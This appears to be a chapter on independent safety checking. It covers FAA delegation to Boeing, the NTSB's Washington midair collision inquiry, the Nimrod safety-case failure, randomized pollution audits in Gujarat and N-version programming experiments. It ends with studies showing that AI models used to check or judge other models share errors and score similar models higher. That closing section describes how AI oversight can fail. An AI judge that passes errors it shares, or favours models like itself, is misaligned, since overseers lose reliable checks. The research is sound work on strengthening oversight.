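Boeing never lost its wider delegated powers. In 2022 it asked the FAA to renew them for five years and got three, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed them for another three. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. After eight months of this, the FAA reported that production quality was comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume certifying all of them. The FAA argued that this would let inspectors spend more time looking for risks earlier in production.

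Alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing was a sensible test, because both certified aircraft from the same factories in the same months. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, so they may have been unusually careful, a problem that also affects mock attacks on nuclear sites. Similar results could also mean that both missed the same hidden defects. The test is most useful if the new arrangement actually moves inspectors to the assembly line, where they could see the bolts before the lining goes on. The test covered inspections at the end of production, so it has little bearing on whether Boeing's employees should approve novel designs like MCAS.

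### An investigator outside the department

The NTSB began work in 1967 as an independent agency within the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. In 1974, Congress decided that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies (quoted in the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*), because accidents may reveal failings in the department's own rules and operations. The NTSB left the department in 1975.

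The law supports this separation with money and access. The NTSB sends Congress a copy of its budget request at the same time as it sends one to the White House, and no other agency may insist on reviewing the request first. Its powers to obtain evidence, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, are broad:

- Its staff can enter an accident site, inspect related records and facilities, and test the wreckage.
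- It alone decides how to carry out those tests and who may watch.
- It can issue subpoenas and ask a federal court to enforce them.
- Since 2024 it has been able to require the design data it needs to run its own simulations of an accident.

Japan's nuclear regulator relies much more on the companies' calculations.

The NTSB cannot write a rule, fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The secretary of transportation has 90 days to accept, partly accept or refuse a recommendation it sends, and must give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the reply. By 2024 it had issued more than 15,500 recommendations to all recipients and closed about 12,700. Recipients had carried out 82% of the closed recommendations, or about two-thirds of all those issued, and some of the rest were still open. The figure is impressive for a body that cannot compel action, but it counts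 a new checklist and a costly change to every airliner equally, and it does not show how long the changes took.

### Manufacturers as parties to an investigation

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it relies on outside experts. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains how this works. The NTSB invites companies and other organizations to join an investigation as "parties" if they can supply technical knowledge. After a crash, these might include the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union. The FAA is a party by law. The parties' experts help gather facts and report to the NTSB, but their lawyers may not take part. The parties check the factual reports for accuracy and can submit their own proposed findings, which the NTSB makes public. They don't take part in the analysis or help write the final report.

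The NTSB's approach is another way to deal with the shortage of expertise that justifies delegation. In both systems, a Boeing engineer explains a Boeing aircraft to the government. Under delegation, the engineer may also make the decision. In an NTSB investigation, NTSB staff decide what the evidence means, and the manufacturer's rivals, customers and regulator may be working on the same evidence.

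The parties can still influence the result, because the analysis depends on which facts they help to find. Many of them also expect lawsuits over the same accident. RAND researchers who studied the system in 2000 warned about this conflict of interest and urged the NTSB to use more outside experts. The NTSB can punish a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024, after finding that Boeing had given reporters unreleased information about the Alaska Airlines door panel, it cut off the company's access to the investigation's information and barred it from questioning witnesses at the hearing. Its subpoena power was little help in finding out who had removed the panel, because Boeing had never recorded it.

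### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died.

The helicopter was following Route 4, an FAA route along the east bank of the Potomac with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was crossing the river to land on runway 33. A helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach, and closer if it drifted over the water, according to the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025). The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's crew had twice told the controller that they could see the jet, and the controller had left them to avoid it.

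The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with latent conditions at the FAA, which had put the helicopter route too close to the approach path, had not regularly reviewed it and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The statement lists the helicopter crew's failure after these conditions. The crew flew too high and failed to avoid the jet, and the controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although the tower had enough staff to split the work. The FAA and Eastern Air Lines, by contrast, stopped at the active failures when they blamed mechanics for missing oil seals.

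The NTSB found signs of the danger in several sets of records.

| Record | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of airliners and helicopters near the airport | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters closer than one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, 85 of them closer than 1,500 feet and 200 feet |
| Radar tracks of aeroplanes and of helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, including 348 within 500 feet |
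| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports describing close calls with helicopters |
| Automatic risk alerts for the area | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 alerts, none of which the FAA classified as a near collision |

The airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in the period covered by the first row, and there was one encounter for every 62 of them. The usual radar rule requires aircraft to be at least a mile and a half apart sideways or 500 feet apart vertically, and all 15,214 encounters fell short of both distances. Many were probably routine, because pilots who agree to avoid other traffic by eye can choose their own distance, and controllers used this method whenever the weather allowed. The closest 85, about two a month, are less likely to have been routine.

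The FAA had other warnings besides the airport's numbers. Missing the numbers alone would have been defensible, since they stand out in hindsight and the FAA had no standard measure for comparing airports. But after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group that included controllers from the airport's tower proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. The group made further proposals in later years, and members didn't recall senior managers explaining why nothing came of them. It also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that the FAA refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground.

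The FAA's rules required annual reviews of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any for Washington. In 2023 the facility that guides aircraft towards the airport asked for fewer arrivals per hour. The facility's manager said the request went no further because it was "too political".

In 2004, the FAA set up an internal office to oversee the safety of air traffic control. The agency also had most of the data, but staff who reviewed the automatic alerts mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and an encounter could be dangerous without breaking one. The Army did not take part in the industry's data-sharing programme, and pilots in the helicopter's brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Nobody outside the tower combined this information and recognised the danger until the NTSB did so after the crash.

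Being outside the FAA helped the NTSB hear from people who would not have spoken up internally. Some air traffic staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist waited until her retirement was final before talking to investigators. At the NTSB's hearing, officials had to seat FAA managers apart from their subordinates out of concern that the managers were influencing the answers. But the NTSB needed the FAA's cooperation, and Homendy said the FAA had repeatedly failed to provide information, sometimes after agreeing to. By the time of the final report, the FAA had not provided its own analysis of helicopter traffic around the airport.

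### Recommendations without power

On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended closing the dangerous part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were using runway 33 or taking off from the opposite end. The FAA removed that part from its charts three days later, after years of failing to act on the tower group's proposals. The NTSB's standing may have helped, but the 67 deaths had changed the political pressure on the FAA, which had already restricted helicopters near the airport.

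The NTSB has had much less success when its recommendations call for expensive equipment. It had long wanted more aircraft to carry receivers that pick up the positions of nearby aircraft and warn the pilots. One of its recommendations followed a 2019 collision between sightseeing aircraft in Alaska, and in November 2024 the FAA replied that the existing requirements were adequate. The Washington collision happened about two months later, and the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to adopt its earlier recommendations as a contributing factor. At the NTSB's hearing, an FAA official said the agency now supported requiring the receivers on more aircraft.

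The final report made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Another called for an independent panel to review the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organization. The NTSB has since had to campaign for its recommendations. Homendy was urging Congress to act in July 2026 (WTOP News, 2026, *After Reagan National midair collision probe, NTSB chair urges Congress to act*). In November, Homendy pressed for safety fixes before the Army resumed practice flights near the airport (Carter, 2026, *NTSB chief presses for safety fixes before Army resumes flights near DCA*).

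The NTSB's independence has weakened. By law the president could remove its members only for cause, on the same grounds as members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without giving a reason, according to Democracy Forward, the group representing Brown in court. In March 2026 the White House dismissed another member, Todd Inman, citing reports that he drank on the job and harassed staff, which Inman denied (Funk, 2026, *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct*). That June the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, whose members had the same legal protection as the NTSB's.

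Brown and Inman were among the five members who signed the urgent recommendations on Route 4. A third signer, Michael Graham, was due to retire in autumn 2026, leaving the board with three members unless another took office by 2 October, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*. Nothing in the public record connects the dismissals to the collision inquiry, and the board put the FAA first among the causes eight months after Brown's removal. But future members will depend on the president for their jobs, much as Boeing's authorized employees depended on the company for their pay.

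## The RAF Nimrod loss and the Military Aviation Authority

In 2004 an independent adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence endorsed a safety assessment of the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of the Royal Air Force (RAF), without reading it. Two years later a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The ministry responded by creating a regulator for military flying, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). The MAA is separate from the units that fly the aircraft and the teams that support them, but belongs to the same ministry.

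### The fire

The aircraft, XV230, had finished refuelling in flight on 2 September 2006 when its crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They turned towards Kandahar, but the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. About six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a pipe carrying very hot air.

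Engineers had created this latent condition over about twenty years. They fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, added a duct for an extra cooling system in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

An RAF board of inquiry worked out the likely physical causes, although most of the wreckage had disappeared. In December 2007 the defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine how the ministry had satisfied itself that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The inquiry had no statutory powers, sat in ministry premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. But Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought that its conclusions and its naming of the people responsible left no doubt about its independence.

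### A safety case that nobody checked

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. It had already begun work on the Nimrod's safety case in April 2001, and finished in March 2005 at a cost of more than £400,000.

Three organizations took part. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had designed and modified the Nimrod, identified and assessed the hazards. It was therefore judging its own designs, as Boeing employees do when they act for the FAA. The ministry's Nimrod project team managed the work and dealt with the hazards that BAE left unresolved. QinetiQ, formed from the ministry's research laboratories, was the independent adviser.

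According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a fire around the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not tell them how many hazards remained. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the ministry's side signed off the work during a PowerPoint presentation.

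QinetiQ did not check that BAE had graded the risks properly or had included evidence that they were under control. The representative it sent to the most important meeting was poorly briefed and asked no searching questions. QinetiQ then signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports, contrary to the relevant regulations.

BAE's misleading presentation partly explains why QinetiQ gave its support, but an adviser who relies on that presentation provides no independent check. QinetiQ had also never established its role, and the project team had failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. Everyone at the handover could therefore assume that QinetiQ, as the independent company present, had done an audit, although nobody had clearly asked it to. This is close to what Sagan called social shirking.

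Another possible reason is that QinetiQ feared losing the ministry's business. The Register (2007) reported figures from Britain's National Audit Office showing that the ministry still owned 19% of QinetiQ after selling the rest, and had provided about 57% of its revenue in 2006. However, the ministry awarded most of that work without competition, and much of it was for running test sites that the ministry could not do without, so one awkward report on the Nimrod would probably not have lost QinetiQ much business. Haddon-Cave called the company's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", which fits carelessness at least as well as fear of losing business.

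The Nimrod failure was more basic than those at the Bradken foundry and the Hamaoka nuclear plant, where a checker who read every page would have found complete and satisfactory figures. BAE's reports left many of the aircraft's hazards open with only a vague recommendation for further work, which any careful reader should have noticed.

Reviewing the outstanding hazards might still not have saved XV230. The project team later reviewed them and classed H73 as "tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader, George Baber, later said they had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. To help, an adviser would have had to dispute that grade, which requires engineers who know the aircraft well. The cooling-system duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, four months before the ministry finished the safety case,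 and this would have given the adviser strong evidence.

### "Safe anyway"

BAE, the project team and QinetiQ all assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. This made the safety case seem like mere paperwork, with little reason to read it closely. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) described two more assumptions that made this one worse. One was that such an elaborate safety system must work, and the other was that the ministry could relax once it had given the job to the manufacturer.

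A long service record is evidence of safety, but thirty years without a fire of this kind is compatible, at the usual 95% limit, with one such fire in the fleet every ten years. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about fifteen years old in 2004, so the record could not rule out a fire from an overflow during refuelling every five years. Nimrods had also been flying much more intensively since the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, so the earlier years were a poorer guide to the risk.

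The record was less reassuring than it looked. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, but nobody was tracking the trend in leaks or analysing past failures of the hot-air ducts. Maintenance staff would have known something about both, but nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

### Cuts and reorganizations

In 1998 an RAF review team warned that Nimrod units had too few people, declining experience and too few working aircraft for the amount of flying they were doing. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes how the ministry's logistics organization, which included the Nimrod project team, then had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while going through one reorganization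 after another. A former senior RAF officer recalled that by 2004 promotion depended on being "on top of your budget", whereas previously it had depended on being on top of airworthiness.

Several internal checks disappeared in the same period. The ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and stopped full airworthiness audits. It also lost the Inspectorate of Flight Safety, which had carried out the 1998 review. Baber said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of senior officers above him from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. Meanwhile, the Nimrods had to keep flying longer than planned because their replacement was late.

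Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them. They explain less about the two companies, which did not have the ministry's savings targets. Haddon-Cave also listed the imposition of "business" principles among twelve parallels with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, but Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, considers this parallel poorly justified in its summary, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The loss of specific posts and audits is stronger evidence than a general change of culture, because it removed people who might have questioned the safety case.

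### How the companies responded

The day after the Haddon-Cave report was published, BAE apologized "unreservedly" for failing to follow its own procedures properly. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) did not dispute any particular finding, but the company resisted the wider conclusions, saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Two weeks later, its chairman, Dick Olver, told a public meeting that Haddon-Cave had interviewed only 19 BAE officials and refused to be diverted by comments about 19 people, according to *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) by Campaign Against Arms Trade, an opponent of the company.

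BAE was right that the source of the fuel remained in some doubt. Haddon-Cave considered an overflow most likely and a leaking coupling second. But the hot pipe certainly ignited the fuel, and BAE had left that hazard open whatever the source. Haddon-Cave had also questioned BAE's ethics. Nineteen interviews may be too few to judge the ethics of a company with about 105,000 employees, but the number of hazards BAE left unresolved doesn't depend on those interviews.

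QinetiQ said it would take time to digest the findings and would seek to learn from them. Its chief executive's departure was announced a day after publication, but the company said it had been planning the succession for over a year (City AM's *Qinetiq chief executive quits one day after critical RAF Nimrod crash report*).

### Writing closer to the aircraft, regulating further away

Haddon-Cave wanted to change both who wrote safety cases and who regulated them. He recommended that the ministry stop paying outside companies to write them and give a major role to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. In 2001, a railway inspector had given much the same advice to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, calling the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". That inquiry also heard that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether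 the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for reasons why an aircraft might be dangerous instead of trying to show that it was safe.

Regulation, by contrast, was to become independent of the people doing the flying. In December 2009 the defence secretary told Parliament how the government would create a Military Aviation Authority (MAA) (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The MAA began work in April 2010 and issued its own regulations in August 2011. In 2013 Haddon-Cave said it was well on the way to becoming a world-class organization, though this was early praise from the person who had proposed it.

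Since April 2015 the MAA has been part of the Defence Safety Authority (DSA), which also regulates defence activities at sea, on land and in nuclear work. The DSA reports to the defence secretary, who issued its charter, not to the heads of the RAF, Army or Navy. Unlike the NTSB, it writes and enforces binding safety rules. It also gathers its own information. Its *Annual Assurance Report* (2018) drew on about 1,500 audits and inspections, far more than QinetiQ did for the Nimrod.

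The MAA's safety case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, makes the "operating duty holder", a senior person responsible for the flying, rather than the MAA decide whether the benefit of an operation justifies an aircraft's remaining risk. Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own the risk case. There is a good argument for the ministry's choice, because a commander may have to accept more danger to protect troops on the ground, and a regulator cannot easily judge when that is worthwhile. The choice also makes one identifiable person answerable, whereas responsibility for the Nimrod had been spread among many. But the duty holder needs the aircraft to fly, and SUBSAFE does not let a programme manager with a similar interest accept such risks.

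The regulator also shares people with the armed forces. The MAA's first head, Timo Anderson, was an RAF air marshal, and so is Alan Gillespie, who now runs the DSA. Senior officers understand military flying and can get the attention of other officers. One junior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that "when a 3-Star is interested in safety, everyone is interested in safety", and an air marshal is a three-star officer. But someone who has spent a career in the RAF may also share its beliefs about which aircraft are safe, and a shared belief disabled all three checks on the Nimrod.

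Accident investigation is less separate from regulation than it is in American civil aviation. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA annual assurance report* for 2020–21 explains that the Defence Accident Investigation Branch is part of the DSA, alongside the regulators. If weak regulation contributed to a crash, the branch's investigators would have to criticize their own organization, unlike the NTSB's.

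### What the regulator has reported

The MAA has been willing to criticise. In its *Defence Air Safety Annual Report*, its director could give only "limited assurance" of air safety for September 2014 to March 2015, the same judgement as in the previous assessment. In 2016 the RAF effectively grounded its six Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found serious wiring problems, which later reports described as a fire risk. Aerossurance notes that engineers at a seminar the next year were still discussing the aircraft's use of a type of insulation that had fed a fatal airliner fire in 1998. The RAF stopped flying the Sentries before anyone died, but it had been slow to deal with a known hazard in an ageing aircraft.

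The latest assessment, the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), covers the year to March 2026. The RAF's Air Command was one of only three organizations out of eight to score above "limited" for safety. Defence Equipment and Support, the successor to the logistics organization that supported the Nimrod, was not among them. These grades suggest that safety is better in military flying than in most of defence, but they are the regulator's opinions and do not measure how often aircraft crash. The DSA is also unlikely to criticize its own independence in a report it writes itself.

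Some of its findings resemble those of 2009. The DSA found that defence organizations still tended to treat committees, internal assurance documents and expressions of confidence as proof that they had risks under control. Skilled staff, including those who check safety, were scarce. Gillespie described old equipment staying in service longer, money moving to other priorities and another large reorganization. The Nimrod project team had faced all three before 2006.

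The DSA can take these warnings to the defence secretary, but it needs the rest of the ministry to act on them. It saw little collective action from the ministry's Defence Safety Committee on its previous annual report, and urged the committee to respond credibly to this one.

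## Experiments on separate checkers

Accident histories cannot show how much of a failure came from a lack of independence. QinetiQ might have read BAE's reports if the Ministry of Defence had not been its main customer, but nobody can rerun the Nimrod safety case with a different client. Experiments allow such comparisons. One in India changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, and one in the United States had 27 people write the same program separately. More recently, researchers have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes, which matters because developers now use models to check other models.

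### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered yearly audits by outside firms for the factories most likely to pollute. The auditors measured air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board, which could fine a factory, cut off its water and electricity or close it. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. By 2009 the auditors, the factories and the board all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

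The board then let four economists test a different arrangement at 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules, and the other 240 kept the old ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe the trial in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of public policies, gives the details in *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

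| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average, by negotiation | 45,000 rupees, fixed |
| Checks on the auditor | None | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, without saying when |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

The colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules, so the economists could compare what auditors reported with the plants' actual pollution. At these plants, 29% of audit reports falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the reported readings were just under the limit, but the colleges found only 19% of plants in that range.

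The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's later *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this drop as 28%. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more accurately at the plants under the new rules. These were the same people with the same training and instruments, so the improvement came from more honest reporting under the new rules, not from finding better auditors.

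The trial cannot show which change mattered most. Under the old rules, an honest auditor risked losing the factory's business, and random assignment removed that risk. But the new fee was also almost twice the old one. A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, so an auditor who did every test for the old fee of 24,000 would have lost money, and some probably skipped tests and made up the readings. The repeat measurements might have kept auditors honest even if the factories had gone on paying them. Comparing the same auditor at two plants can't separate these effects, because the fee, the source of the money and the repeat measurements all changed together. This matters for the design of audit systems, because if the repeat measurements caused most of the improvement, a company could keep paying its own auditors as long as somebody else rechecked a random sample.

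J-PAL thinks it reasonable to expect similar results from adapting these reforms to other kinds of audit. That is most plausible where somebody can repeat the measurement, as with smoke or submarine steel, and less plausible for a judgement such as how likely a fuel leak is to cause a fire. In the trial, the colleges also used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, so a fault in the standard method would have made both sets of results wrong.

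The board was convinced, and in March 2015 it began using software across the state to assign auditors at random, so that neither officials nor auditors can influence who audits whom.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Checkers can be wrong together even when, unlike Gujarat's auditors, they have no reason to report false figures, as an experiment with computer programs showed. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed making software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer is used. The claim that this method could achieve very high reliability assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

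Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that takes radar readings and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the screening would not remove shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million randomly generated cases. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of cases.

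The test for independence uses each version's own failure rate to calculate how often versions should fail together by chance. Two average versions would each fail on about 700 of the million cases. If their failures were unrelated, the expected number of cases on which both failed would be only about 0.5. For all 27 versions, the software blog Shape of Code, in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), calculates that at least two should fail together on 127 cases. The actual number was 1,255. Chance would typically move the count by about 11 in either direction, so it cannot explain a difference of more than 1,100. On two of the cases, eight versions failed at once.

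Voting still reduced failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson give the average failure rate of three versions voting together as 0.004%, about one-seventeenth of the rate for a single version. But if three versions with the average failure rate had failed independently, their vote would have been wrong in only about 0.00015% of cases, less than a twentieth as often.

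Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and his former students. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had worked casually, that 200 tests were far too few, that the programming problem was small, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that UCLA's own experiments had produced different results.

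Knight and Leveson replied that the students had done their own testing before their programs faced the 200 cases, which were only an entry requirement, and that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA study that the critics relied on most counted identical faults in the code but did not test whether versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. A later analysis of 20 programs from a NASA project at four universities did test this, and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, was part of the group that did the analysis.

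The reply is convincing on the main point, because the critics had offered no experiment in which a better process made failures independent. The critics were right that the programs were small, averaging about 550 lines, and that real systems have professional programmers. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to this one problem from the start. But one of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience and still shared failures with a student who had none. Programs from the two universities, 3,000 miles apart, also shared failures, so attending the same classes cannot explain them.

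A better explanation is that some cases are hard for everyone. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that even apparently different mistakes could make versions fail on the same inputs, because those inputs caused difficulty in several parts of the solution. They concluded that minor differences in how teams worked would do little to prevent this. Difficulty therefore has the same effect as the rushed schedule in the earlier numerical example, but giving the second team its own schedule would not remove it.

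In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification, of which 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Most of the faulty programs mishandled the same two conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but three points nearly in a line fit inside a much smaller one. Of 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

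Three programs voting together averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for one program alone, which Ron and colleagues consider strong support for voting. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, single programs averaged 173, not much more than the voting groups. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have averaged about 0.3 failures in a three-way vote. Voting was good at overruling a mistake that only one program made, but much less useful when many programs shared the mistake. The specification may have contributed to the shared mistakes, since all the programs were written from it and parts of it are ambiguous. According to Shape of Code, there is no known published study that measures how much a shared specification contributes.

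### Errors that AI models share

Several companies now train advanced AI models, so an organization can have one company's model check the work of another's. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task that matched résumés to jobs. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

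Some of this agreement arises only because certain wrong answers are tempting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and good models may prefer them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this using 38 models and ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and counted only the agreement beyond what that would explain. After this correction, the average pair still agreed more than chance would predict.

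They also used file-compression software to look for patterns shared by two models' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. Pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 for shared errors, and pairs with the least similar scored 0.086. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference by itself. A buyer could use such a test to choose a second model without access to its training data, though the study shows only an association.

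Other researchers have studied models as judges, which grade answers or choose the better of two. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

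*independent judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

On Kohli's three sets of sentences, panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, so people seem to share fewer errors than models do. But the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, which favours human judges. On a task with clearer answers, choosing the better of two responses, Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about 2.0 independent judges, slightly fewer than before.

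Newer models were no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each chose the better response 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the six leading models in the study, the average error correlation between judges from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's three Gemini models.

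Choosing a model from a different developer therefore does not reliably make its errors different. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small study, using an auditor from another model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the model it was meant to complement. Asking a different model is still better than asking the same one again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on rough estimation questions and found a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

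The figures also vary a lot between tasks. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 questions, while Kohli found 0.60 for versions of the same two models. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap, so an organization would need to measure shared errors on the kind of work it wants checked.

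None of these studies establishes why the errors coincide. Models may learn the same mistakes from similar training data, or some questions may simply be hard, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one dataset on which all 32 judges disagreed with the human answer, but noted that difficulty alone could produce such clusters. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for weaker models, the correlation among the leading models barely changed. This suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation, although different questions may be hard for strong models.

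When a second model misses a mistake, the result is equally bad for the person relying on it whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If both models learned the mistake from common sources, different training data could help. If the question is hard, it may be better to use another kind of evidence, such as running a program instead of asking a second model to read it.

Models can also be biased when they judge models similar to themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap between models' mistakes and found that judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will tend to mark that mistake as correct. Paying the judge's developer from a central fund, as Gujarat did with its auditors, would not change this.

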